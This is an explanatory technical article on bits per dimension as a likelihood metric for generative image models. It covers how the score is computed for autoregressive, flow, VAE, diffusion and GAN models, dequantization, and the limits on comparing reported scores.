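# Bits per dimension as a measure of generative image models: what it captures and what it misses about sample quality

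## What is bits per dimension?

Bits per dimension (bpd) measures how well a generative image model fits images outside its training data. It is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one colour value of such an image, so lower is better. Researchers have used it since the mid-2010s to rank image models of different designs. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, still describe average log-likelihood, of which bpd is a rescaled form, as the default metric for generative models. But the calculation uses only the probabilities the model assigns to existing images, not the pictures it generates. A model can have an excellent score and generate poor pictures, or a bad score and generate convincing ones, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) argued in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*.

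### Images as vectors, models as distributions

In the usual 8-bit RGB format, a digital colour photograph stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. An image with D such values is a vector in {0, …, 255}^D, and a "dimension" in bits per dimension is one entry of that vector, or one colour value of one pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs used throughout this literature, are 32 by 32 pixels, so D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

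Here, a generative model is a probability distribution Q over all such vectors. For CIFAR-10 there are 256^3,072 of them, a number with about 7,400 digits, so no model can store a table with one probability per image. The main families of models differ in how they define Q without one.

An autoregressive model predicts each colour value from the ones before it. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced networks that go through an image row by row from the top left and, for each colour value, output a probability for each of the 256 possibilities. The probability of the image is the product of the probabilities given to its actual values.

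A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps an image to simple random noise of the same size. The density of the image can be computed exactly from the density of the noise by correcting for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that image. *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding* (Ho, Lohn and Abbeel, 2019) gives the formula.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into images. Computing the exact probability of an image is intractable because it requires integrating over every code that could have produced the image. Training therefore maximises a computable lower bound, which Shirvani (2026) derives in *Image Generation Models*.

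A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to images in many steps, so it can turn pure noise into an image. *Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a type of VAE with a very long chain of codes, and it also has a bound on the likelihood.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a discriminator to tell generated images from real ones and a generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, note that GANs can learn complex models for which maximum likelihood is infeasible. However, a GAN doesn't provide a usable probability for a given image, so it normally has no bpd.

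### The formula

The likelihood of an image x is the probability Q(x) that the model assigns to it (or, for flows and other models of continuous values, a probability density). Likelihoods of whole images are absurdly small numbers, so researchers work with the logarithm and flip its sign to get a positive quantity, the negative log-likelihood or NLL. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. With base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, bits. For N test images x₁, …, x_N, each with D colour values,

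bpd = −(1/N) Σ log₂ Q(xₙ) / D = NLL / (D ln 2),

where NLL is the average over the test images in nats.

The simplest model, which assigns every colour value a probability of 1/256 regardless of its neighbours, is a useful baseline. Each value contributes log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so the model scores exactly 8 on any 8-bit image. A model that scores above 8 does worse than guessing uniformly at random.

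### Bits as code length

"Bits" is meant literally here, in a sense that goes back to Shannon (1948). *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* extended communication theory to include how a message's statistical structure allows shorter encodings, generally by giving common messages shorter codes than rare ones. The ideal code length for a message with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a message that turns up half the time gets one bit and one that turns up an eighth of the time gets three. An image's negative log-likelihood in base 2 is therefore its ideal code length under the model, and bpd is that length divided by the number of colour values in the image.

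Ho and colleagues cite the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which guarantees that a decodable code with these lengths exists once each length is rounded up to a whole number. For an image that takes thousands of bits, the rounding is negligible. The inequality doesn't show how to construct the code efficiently. A general-purpose method such as Huffman coding would need the model's probability for every possible image, so the work would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

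Autoregressive models avoid this because they handle one value at a time. Van den Oord and Schrauwen (2014) describe the procedure in *The Student-t Mixture as a Natural Image Patch Prior*. An arithmetic coder, an algorithm that turns a sequence of symbols into a bit string of nearly ideal length, encodes each colour value using a table of probabilities conditional on the values already encoded. The decoder has already recovered those values, so it can compute the same table and decode the next one. The procedure adds only a small overhead.

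Compression with VAEs uses a different technique, bits-back coding, whose average code length matches the variational bound rather than the exact likelihood. Ho and colleagues extended it to flows and measured code lengths that agreed closely with the theory. Kingma and colleagues used it with their diffusion model and came close to the theoretical optimum. So bpd describes compression that people have implemented with several kinds of model. It leaves out the size of the network, which sender and receiver must both already have.

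### A worked example

Kingma and colleagues reported an upper bound of 2.65 bpd on CIFAR-10 for their diffusion model. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, that is about 8,141 bits (5,643 nats), or 1,018 bytes. The raw image takes 3,072 bytes, so the model's code is about a third of the size. Since 2^2.65 is about 6.3, the model's uncertainty about each colour value is, on average, equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely values, compared with the 256 that the raw format allows.

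Later diffusion work has lowered the figure slightly. *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise* (2023) reached 2.55 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and Shen and colleagues reached 2.50. The table converts these and some older CIFAR-10 scores.

| Model | bpd | Bits per image | Bytes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 8.00 | 24,576 | 3,072 |
| Multivariate Gaussian, as listed by van den Oord and colleagues | 4.70 | 14,438 | 1,805 |
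| Best recurrent network of van den Oord and colleagues | 3.00 | 9,216 | 1,152 |
| Kingma and colleagues | ≤ 2.65 | 8,141 | 1,018 |
| *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise* | 2.55 | 7,834 | 979 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2.50 | 7,680 | 960 |

A Gaussian model, which captures only the average colours and the pairwise correlations between values, already removes 3.3 of the 8 bits per dimension. All the improvements since 2016 add up to no more than half a bit.

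Because bits per dimension is an average over D dimensions, a small value can still amount to many bits per image. A difference of 0.01 bpd on CIFAR-10 is 30.7 bits, or about 21.3 nats, per image. This means the better model makes a typical test image (by the geometric mean) about 1.8 billion times more likely. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) notes that the 0.02 bits per dimension its model stores in the latent code amount to 61 bits per image. For larger images, the same difference in bpd amounts to more bits. At 64 by 64 pixels, D is 12,288, and 0.01 bpd is about 85 nats per image.

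### Entropy, KL divergence and the unknown floor

How low could the score go? Suppose that test images come from some true distribution P. The expected code length under the model Q is the cross-entropy between the two, and it splits into two parts:

Σ P(x) log₂ (1/Q(x)) = Σ P(x) log₂ (1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the average code length for someone who knew P exactly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from the data to the model, the extra length that comes from using Q in place of P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Dividing through by D gives

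expected bpd = (entropy of the data + KL divergence from data to model) / D.

A one-pixel image shows how entropy and KL divergence add up to the score. If the pixel is dark three times out of four and bright otherwise, its entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each outcome a probability of one half needs 1 bit on average, so its KL divergence is 0.19 bits. An overconfident model that gives the bright pixel a probability of only 1 in 100 needs 1.67 bits on average. This is worse because the bright pixel, which occurs one time in four, takes 6.6 bits to encode. A model that gives the bright pixel zero probability has an infinite score.

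Only the KL term depends on the model, so maximising average log-likelihood is the same as minimising KL divergence, an equivalence that Theis and colleagues rely on throughout. Differences between scores are also easier to interpret than the scores themselves for this reason. Van den Oord and colleagues measured 3.14 bpd on CIFAR-10 for their convolutional network and 3.00 for their best recurrent one. Both figures include the entropy of the data, which cancels when we subtract them, so the recurrent network's distribution is closer to the true one by an estimated 0.14 bits per dimension, or 430 bits per image.

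The entropy term, by contrast, is unknown for photographs, because researchers have samples from P but no formula for it. They do know that the entropy is above zero, since it could be zero only if every photograph were identical. Camera sensors also add random noise that no model can predict. A bpd score gives only an upper bound on the entropy, because KL divergence cannot be negative. If a model scores 2.50 bpd on CIFAR-10, the entropy of CIFAR-10 images is at most about 2.5 bits per dimension, give or take the error from using a finite test set. The true figure could be 2.4 or 1.9, so bpd cannot support a statement such as "this model is 90 per cent of the way to perfect".

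The lowest achievable bpd also depends on the dataset. The same 2016 paper reports 3.86 bpd for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, well above its CIFAR-10 result at the same size. Van den Oord and colleagues explain that ImageNet has more varied images, and that these were also less blurry after shrinking, which made neighbouring pixels harder to predict from one another.

### How the unit came into use

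The measure grew out of work on small image patches, where density modelling and compression were closely related. Van den Oord and Schrauwen fitted mixture models to 8 by 8 pixel patches and compared them first by log-likelihood and then as compressors. Their Student-t mixture beat a Gaussian mixture in both comparisons. To compress colour photographs losslessly, it needed 11.83 bits per pixel, against 12.07 for the Gaussian mixture, 12.40 for JPEG 2000 and 24 for the raw file. Since a colour pixel has three values, 11.83 bits per pixel is about 3.94 bits per dimension.

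Researchers usually reported log-likelihoods of image patches in nats per patch, which made them hard to compare with results for whole images. Theis and Bethge (2015), in *Generative Image Modeling Using Spatial LSTMs*, wanted to make that comparison because their recurrent model worked on images of any size. They converted the patch results to bits per pixel, correcting for preprocessing, so 152.1 nats per patch became 3.346 bits per pixel. They kept the sign of the log-likelihood, so higher values were better.

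The present convention dates from a 2016 paper on pixel recurrent networks by van den Oord and colleagues. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they followed common practice and reported nats per image. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they divided the negative log-likelihood by the number of colour values, reported it in bits, and explained the result as the number of bits needed to compress each value. Others soon adopted the measure, and *VFlow* (2020), on a type of normalizing flow, credits it to the 2016 paper. The name took longer to settle. *PixelCNN++* (2017) calls the same quantity "bits per sub-pixel", and "bits/dim" is still common. Bits per *pixel* is a different number, three times as large for a colour image.

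### The usual companion: FID

Papers that report bpd often also report a proxy for how good the generated pictures look. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), for example, reports bpd on test images and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on 50,000 generated ones. Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017. They passed real images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and used the activations of its last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers per image, to describe the visual content. They then computed the mean and covariance of these descriptions for each set, treated each set as a Gaussian, and measured the distance between the two Gaussians: FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½), where m and C are the mean and covariance for generated images, m_w and C_w are those for real ones,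 and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. In their tests, FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of faces. FID is an imperfect proxy, and *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) discusses cases in which individual pictures improve while FID gets worse. FID requires only pictures from a model, so it applies to GANs as well as to models with a likelihood.

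## How is the score computed for different kinds of model?

Computing bits per dimension requires Q(x), the probability that the model assigns to each test image. Autoregressive models with discrete outputs give this probability exactly. Flows give a density, which researchers still have to convert into a probability, and VAEs and diffusion models usually give only a bound on the probability. GANs don't provide it, so researchers have had to estimate it by other means, with mixed results.

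### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model splits Q(x) into one factor per colour value. In the networks of van den Oord and colleagues, the prediction for a pixel's red value depends on all earlier pixels. The prediction for green also depends on the red value, and the prediction for blue on both. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for a single image

bpd = −(1/D) Σᵢ log₂ Q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

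An autoregressive model gives an exact score, and a convolutional one can compute it quickly. The whole test image is available from the start, so the network can compute all 3,072 conditional distributions for a CIFAR-10 image in one parallel pass. Masks on the convolutions prevent the prediction for each colour value from using that value or any later ones. Generating an image is much slower, because each sampled value has to go back into the network before it can predict the next.

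Van den Oord and colleagues used a softmax for each conditional distribution. The network outputs 256 numbers a₀, …, a₂₅₅, and the softmax turns them into probabilities, Q(k) = exp(a_k) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). The resulting distribution can have any shape, including several peaks. But a softmax treats the 256 values as unordered categories, so the network has to learn from data that 128 is close to 127 and 129. It also requires many outputs. Brian Keng counts 786,432 for one CIFAR-10 image in *A Note on Using Log-Likelihood for Generative Models*.

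*PixelCNN++* replaced the softmax with a discretized logistic mixture. The network predicts a smooth distribution over a continuous colour intensity, and the probability of the integer x is the area under the curve between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

Q(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ [σ((x + 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ)].

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and each component i of the mixture has a weight πᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a width sᵢ. About five components were enough. The area extends down to −∞ for x = 0 and up to +∞ for x = 255, so no probability falls outside the valid range. This also gives the two end values extra probability, which suits CIFAR-10, where 255 is much more common than the values just below it.

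If a single component is centred on 128 and has width 2, the value 128 has a probability of 0.124 and takes 3.0 bits to encode. The value 130 takes 3.3 bits and 140 takes 9.6, more than the 8 bits of a uniform guess. A model scores well when its distributions are narrow where it can predict accurately and wide where it can't.

Maat and Bloem (2026), in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters*, compared several output distributions on the PixelCNN++ architecture. Besides rounded versions of the logistic, normal and Laplace distributions, they tested Dalap, which is defined directly on the integers and falls off geometrically on both sides of a centre μ: Q(n) ∝ γ^|n−μ|, with γ between 0 and 1. They also tested a "bitwise" distribution, which represents each colour value as eight binary digits and predicts each digit independently. The table gives the bpd of these distributions on CIFAR-10.

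| Output distribution | One component | Mixture of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Discretized Laplace | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| Dalap | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| Discretized logistic | 3.18 | 3.02 |
| Discretized normal | 3.37 | 3.07 |
| Softmax over 256 values | 4.55 | not tested |
| Bitwise | 5.66 | 8.02 |

With ten components, the four bell-shaped or peaked distributions are within 0.05 bpd of each other. Maat and Bloem trained each model only once, because a run took several days, so the order among those four could easily be noise. The softmax result probably reflects how that model trained, not a limit of the softmax, since van den Oord and colleagues reached 3.14 bpd with a softmax on a convolutional network in 2016. The bitwise distribution predicts each binary digit independently, so it cannot concentrate on just the neighbouring values 127 and 128, which differ in all eight digits. Its mixture did slightly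 worse than uniform guessing.

### Normalizing flows and the change of variables

A flow maps an image x to noise z = f(x), and the density of the noise is a standard Gaussian. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log q(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log-density of the noise that corresponds to x. The second contains the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of f, which is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. In one dimension, f(x) = x/10 shrinks lengths by a factor of ten, so the density at x is a tenth of the Gaussian density at x/10. This factor keeps the total probability at 1.

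Calculating the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for every image would take a lot of computation, so flows are built from simple steps with easy determinants, whose logarithms add up to the total log-determinant. *Flow++* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the common affine coupling layer. It splits the values into two parts, leaves x₁ unchanged and transforms x₂ into y₂ = x₂ · exp(a(x₁)) + b(x₁), where a neural network computes a and b. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the entries of a. The layer is also easy to invert, however complicated the network is, because a and b can be recomputed from the unchanged x₁.

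The formula gives an exact density, not a probability. A density can exceed 1, so its negative logarithm can be below zero, which is impossible for a code length. The density also changes with the units of measurement, as Maat and Bloem point out. A further step is needed before the result counts as bits per dimension.

### Why raw integers allow unlimited scores

Suppose someone fits a continuous density directly to integer pixel values. Take a model that has learned nothing about images and considers all 256 values equally likely, but puts its density only in boxes of width w around the integers. Each box holds a probability of 1/256, so the density inside it is 1/(256w), and the apparent score is

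−log₂ (1/(256w)) = 8 + log₂ w bits per dimension.

When the box width w is 1, the boxes cover the whole range and the score is 8, as it should be. The score is 7 at w = 1/2, 0 at w = 1/256, and −2 at w = 1/1,024. Each halving of the width lowers the score by one bit per dimension, without limit. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal the problem, because their pixel values fall on the same integers. Theis and colleagues warned that, for this reason, likelihoods can become arbitrarily high even on test data.

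A flexible model can reach arbitrarily high density even if it isn't designed with boxes. Keng gives the simplest case, a normal distribution fitted to the single data point x = 0. The best mean is 0 and the best variance is as small as possible, so training drives the density at that point towards infinity.

### Uniform dequantization

The standard remedy is dequantization, which adds noise to the integers so that the data fill the space between them. If u has D independent entries, each uniform between 0 and 1, the noisy image y = x + u can be anywhere in a cube of side 1 with x at one corner. A model with narrow spikes at the integers now scores very poorly, because most noisy values fall where its density is zero.

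Theis and colleagues showed that the score on noisy data also has a definite relation to a score on the original images. Let P(x) be the true distribution of the integer images and p(y) the density of the noisy ones. Since the noise is uniform over a cube of volume 1, p(y) equals P(x) throughout the cube belonging to x. The expected log-density under the model is therefore

∫ p(y) log q(y) dy = Σₓ P(x) ∫ log q(x + u) du,

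where the integral over u covers the cube. Next comes Jensen's inequality: the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Hence

Σₓ P(x) ∫ log q(x + u) du ≤ Σₓ P(x) log ∫ q(x + u) du.

The integral on the right is the total probability that the continuous model puts in the cube. Call it Q(x). It is a proper probability for the integer image x, so the right-hand side is

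Σₓ P(x) log Q(x),

the expected log-likelihood of a discrete model. Changing the sign and dividing by D ln 2 turns the inequality around. The score on noisy data is an upper bound on the bits per dimension of the discrete model Q, and a lossless code could in principle use Q. The score can no longer fall without limit, because the discrete score is never below zero.

The bound is tight only if the density is flat within each cube. Suppose a one-dimensional model puts three quarters of each cell's probability in the left half and one quarter in the right. Its density is then 1.5 Q(x) on the left and 0.5 Q(x) on the right. Under uniform noise, log₂ 1.5 and log₂ 0.5 average to (0.585 − 1)/2, or about −0.21. The model's reported score is therefore about 0.21 bits worse than the score of its discrete version, which doesn't depend on how probability is arranged within a cell.

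*PixelCNN++* compared discretized and continuous versions of its model on CIFAR-10. The discretized version scored 2.92 bpd. Retraining with the same settings, but with uniform noise instead of the rounding step, gave a bound of 3.11. The difference of 0.19 combines slack in the bound with a harder modelling task, because the smooth density has to reproduce flat cells and the sudden peak at 255.

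### Choosing better noise

Ho and colleagues argued that smooth neural networks are badly suited to producing flat cubes with sharp edges. Their alternative, variational dequantization, lets the noise adapt to the image. Let r(u|x) be any noise distribution on the cube. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the integral gives

log Q(x) = log ∫ r(u|x) · q(x + u)/r(u|x) du ≥ E[log q(x + u) − log r(u|x)],

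where E is the average over noise drawn from r, and the inequality is again Jensen's. Uniform noise is the special case r = 1, for which the last term disappears. The gap between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence from r(u|x) to the model's own distribution within the cube, so it closes when the two match. In the example of the uneven cell, noise that falls in the left half three quarters of the time removes the whole 0.21-bit penalty.

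In Flow++, a second, smaller flow generates the noise, and both flows train together. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of each component on CIFAR-10 with models of about equal size after 400 epochs, before any had converged. The full model scored 3.165 bpd. Replacing the learned noise with uniform noise worsened the score by 0.127, to 3.292, whereas replacing either of the two architectural improvements worsened it by only about 0.03. Uniform noise also widened the gap between training and test scores from about 0.02 to 0.06 bpd. So a large part of the improvement over earlier flows came from the learned noise.

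Evaluators can tighten the bound further without retraining, by drawing several noise samples u₁, …, u_K for each image and averaging before taking the logarithm:

log Q(x) ≥ E[log (1/K) Σₖ q(x + uₖ)/r(uₖ|x)].

This is an importance-weighted bound, and it approaches the exact value as K, the number of samples per image, grows. The fully trained Flow++ model scored 3.12 bits per dimension with one sample per image and 3.08 with 16,384.

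Diffusion models have a related problem. In *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) noted that these models run into numerical trouble at zero noise, so training starts from images with a tiny amount of Gaussian noise. The network learns a bell-shaped density around each integer. Evaluation with uniform noise then includes points near the edges of the cell, which are rare in training.

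They solved this by evaluating with the same bell-shaped noise, cut off at the edges of the cell. This truncated-normal dequantization needs no additional training. They chose a starting noise level that puts the edge of the cell three standard deviations from its centre, so the cut removes very little. That level turned out to match the one that Kingma and colleagues' variational diffusion model had learned in training.

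Zheng and colleagues retrained that diffusion model and evaluated it as a flow, by the method described below. On CIFAR-10 it scored 2.78 bpd with uniform noise and 2.64 with truncated-normal noise, a large drop for the same network generating the same pictures. The score of one of their own models fell from 2.74 to 2.60 in the same way. In both cases the bound on the underlying discrete model's score became tighter, but the model itself did not improve.

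### The scaling correction

Most networks work with pixel values scaled to a small range, and the density changes with the scale. If 256 cells of width 1 shrink to fit between 0 and 1, each cell is 1/256 wide, and the density has to be 256 times as high in every dimension to contain the same probability. The negative log-density therefore comes out log₂ 256 = 8 bits per dimension too low, and the evaluator has to add 8. For data scaled to between −1 and 1, cells are 1/128 wide and the correction is 7. In general,

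bpd = −(1/D) log₂ q(scaled image) + log₂ (1/cell width),

averaged over images and noise.

The uniform model, whose correct score is 8, provides a quick check. On the range from 0 to 1, its density is 1, which gives 0 bits, and adding 8 gives 8. On the range from −1 to 1, its density is 1/2 per dimension, which gives 1 bit, and adding 7 also gives 8.

With variational or truncated-normal noise, the formula already includes the correction if the noise is in scaled units. Uniform noise on a cell of width 1/128 has a density of 128 per dimension, so the log r term contributes 7 bits. Adding another 7 would count the correction twice.

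### Variational autoencoders

A VAE's decoder gives the probability Q(x|z) of an image for a code z, and the intractable quantity is the average of Q(x|z) over a fixed or learned distribution of codes, q(z). The encoder provides a distribution r(z|x) over codes that probably produced x, and the same use of Jensen's inequality as before leads to

log Q(x) ≥ E[log Q(x|z)] − KL(r(z|x) ‖ q(z)),

where E is the average over codes drawn from the encoder. This is the variational bound, or ELBO. Its first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image, and the KL term is the net cost of transmitting the code. With the sign changed, the bound gives an upper bound on bits per dimension.

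A toy VAE with two equally likely codes, A and B, shows how the bound depends on the encoder. Suppose an image has a probability of 1/8 under code A and 1/1,024 under code B. Its exact probability is the average of the two, which corresponds to 3.99 bits. If the encoder always picks A, the image takes 3 bits and the code takes 1, so the bound is 4 bits and nearly tight. If the encoder picks A or B with equal probability, the code takes no bits but the image takes an average of 6.5, so the bound is 6.5 bits. The decoder, and hence the true likelihood, is the same in both cases.

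A VAE's score is usually computed from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so a poor score can mean a poor model or a poor encoder. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the model's true distribution over codes given the image. Importance weighting with several codes reduces this gap.

The result is in real bits only if the decoder assigns probabilities to integer pixel values, for example with a discretized logistic distribution. *PixelVAE++* (2019) uses an autoregressive network as its decoder. Given a code, that network computes the probability of the image exactly, but the score of the whole model is still a bound because the average over codes is not computed exactly.

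Dequantization fits the same pattern. *PixelCNN++* points out that a continuous model of noisy images can be read as a VAE whose code is the noisy image. Rounding down recovers the original image exactly, so the reconstruction term is zero. Uniform noise also has a log-density of zero, which leaves only the average log-likelihood of the noisy image.

### Diffusion models: two ways to get a number

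Let z₀ be the image with very little noise and z₁ the image with the maximum amount. The variational bound for a diffusion model then has three parts. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, write it as

−log Q(x) ≤ KL(r(z₁|x) ‖ q(z₁)) + E[−log Q(x|z₀)] + L(x).

The first term measures how much information about the image is left at maximum noise, and is usually tiny. The second is the cost of recovering the integers from z₀. Most of the bits are in the diffusion loss,

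L(x) = ½ E[g(t)² ‖s(z_t, t) − ∇ log r(z_t|x)‖²].

Here t is a random time between 0 and 1, z_t is the image with the corresponding amount of noise, and g(t) depends on the noise schedule. The network's output s estimates the score function, the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest. This "score" is unrelated to the model's score in bpd. The loss compares the estimate with the direction for the image x, which is easy to calculate because the noise is Gaussian. An evaluator draws random times and noise, computes the weighted squared errors and averages them.

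The alternative is to turn the diffusion model into a flow. Reversing the noise normally involves fresh randomness at each step, but there is also a deterministic process, the probability-flow ODE, with the same distribution of noisy images at every time:

dz/dt = f(t) z − ½ g(t)² s(z, t).

The noise schedule fixes f and g. Following this ordinary differential equation forward maps an image to noise, and following it backward maps noise to an image, so it works as a flow with infinitely many infinitesimal steps. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) computes the density by a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula,

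log q(z₀) = log q(z₁) + ∫₀¹ tr J(z_t, t) dt.

J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the right-hand side of the ODE with respect to z. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the rate at which the process expands volume. The integral of this trace replaces the sum of log-determinants in an ordinary flow. A numerical solver follows the image to z₁ and adds up the trace along the way.

For CIFAR-10, an exact trace would take 3,072 derivative calculations at each step of the solver. The Hutchinson trace estimator replaces them with one. It draws a random vector ε whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes εᵀJε, which equals the trace on average. For a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the vector (1, 1) gives a + b + c + d and the vector (1, −1) gives a − b − c + d. The average is a + d, because the off-diagonal entries cancel. *Diffusion Models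 With Learned Adaptive Noise* uses vectors with random entries of 1 and −1; Gaussian entries also work. Averaging over images and repeated runs reduces the error, and the 2020 work reported averages over five runs.

The ODE likelihood, which papers often call exact, is exact only as the density of a continuous point z₀, and even then only up to numerical error. The test image consists of integers, so the evaluator must add dequantization noise, and the resulting bits per dimension are an upper bound on the exact discrete score. Zheng and colleagues could not have improved the figure from 2.78 to 2.64 by changing the noise if 2.78 had already been that score.

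The two methods also evaluate different distributions. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that one network defines both a random reverse process and a deterministic one, each with its own likelihood. Their distributions match only if the network's estimates are perfect. Only the bound is available for the random process. The density can be computed for the deterministic process, which is an ODE, but *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that the usual training objective doesn't guarantee a good likelihood, because a small error in the estimated score function does not by itself limit the KL divergence of the ODE's distribution from the data.

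The variational bound and the ODE gave similar scores for at least one well-trained model. Esfandiari and colleagues trained a variational diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and measured 2.66 bpd with the bound and 2.64 with the ODE and truncated-normal noise. The bound takes less compute because it doesn't need an ODE solver.

### GANs and attempts to estimate their likelihood

A GAN's generator turns a random code z directly into an image, with no encoder or inverse from which to compute a likelihood. For some years researchers filled the gap with Parzen-window estimates. They generated a set of images x₁, …, x_N, typically 10,000, placed a small Gaussian around each, and used the average of these Gaussians as a stand-in for the model's density:

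q̂(x) = (1/N) Σₙ N(x; xₙ, σ²I).

They then reported the log-likelihood of test images under q̂.

Theis and colleagues showed that the Parzen estimate fails in two ways. First, it is inaccurate. They fitted a Gaussian to 6 by 6 patches of CIFAR-10 images, so they could compare the estimate with the true log-likelihood. Even with a very large number of samples, the estimate remained far too low. In 36 dimensions, hardly any sample is close to a given test patch, and whole images have far more dimensions.

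This estimate is inaccurate, and it also ranks models incorrectly. On MNIST, a GAN had an estimate of 225 nats and an early diffusion model 220. Theis and colleagues got 243 when they used real training images in place of generated ones, which amounts to evaluating the true distribution. They then grouped the training images into 10,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm. A trivial model that picks cluster centres at random scored 313 nats, 70 more than the real data.

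K-means scores well because the estimate depends on squared distances between test images and samples, and k-means chooses its centres to make squared distances to the training images small. An average of several similar digits tends to be closer to a new digit than any individual digit is. Yet the model can only produce 10,000 fixed images, so any other image has zero probability and a true log-likelihood of −∞. A measure that scores this model above the data itself cannot show which GAN is better, and Theis and colleagues recommended avoiding it.

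*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more careful method. It requires an output distribution p(x|z), usually Gaussian noise around the generated image, so that every image has some density. The likelihood is then the same kind of integral as for a VAE, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. Averaging p(x|z) over codes drawn at random from p(z) would not work in practice, because almost none of them would generate an image resembling the test image.

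Annealed importance sampling starts with codes from p(z) and moves them gradually through a long series of intermediate distributions, proportional to p(z) p(x|z)^β, as β rises from 0 to 1. At each stage, a few random steps shift the codes towards ones that better explain x, and a running weight records how much the distribution has changed. The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x). *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) notes that the logarithm of this estimate is a stochastic lower bound, too low on average, and that more intermediate distributions make it tighter. Wu and colleagues checked the accuracy with bidirectional Monte Carlo, which gives lower and upper estimates of the true value on data simulated from the model.

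An earlier paper, *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013), had warned that annealed importance sampling tends to be too optimistic. The two statements are compatible because the direction of the error depends on what the method estimates. For models that define probabilities only up to an unknown normalising constant, researchers used the method to estimate that constant, and an underestimate makes every image look too likely. For a GAN, the method estimates the likelihood itself, so an underestimate makes the model look worse than it is.

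Even an accurate estimate applies to the GAN combined with the noise the evaluator added, so it depends on the amount of noise. Computing the estimate also takes a long chain of calculations for each test image.

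## When can two scores be compared?

Two bits-per-dimension scores show which model is better only if they come from the same test images and estimate the same quantity. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, four diffusion models from 2021 to 2024 score 2.65, 2.62, 2.56 and 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Three models tested on an older version of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels score 3.72, 3.69 and 3.67. Adjacent scores in these rankings differ by only 0.01 to 0.06, and several choices unrelated to model quality change the score by more than that.

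Even repeating an evaluation can change a score by 0.01 bits per dimension. Kingma and colleagues reported a variational bound of 2.65 for their diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and Esfandiari and colleagues got 2.66 with the same kind of bound.

### Different images under the same name

Two versions of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels are in use, often under the same name. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the first in 2016, and Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter released the second in 2017. The newer images are easier to predict because they are anti-aliased, which means that the shrinking step smooths out detail too fine for the small image to represent.

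The diffusion ODE method of Zheng and colleagues scores 3.69 on the older version and 3.44 on the newer one. The difference of 0.25 is several times larger than a typical record margin, but it does not reflect the quality of the method. Shen and colleagues mark the older version with an asterisk in one table, but in another they list their own 3.01 on the newer version beside Kingma and colleagues' 3.72 on the older one without any mark. They also report that the older version is no longer accessible, although Esfandiari and colleagues used it in a paper published a month later.

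Scores also depend on image resolution. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion that trains the velocity of an ODE directly, scored 3.53 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, 3.31 at 64 by 64 and 2.90 at 128 by 128. Neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike in a larger version of the same photograph because they are closer together in the scene.

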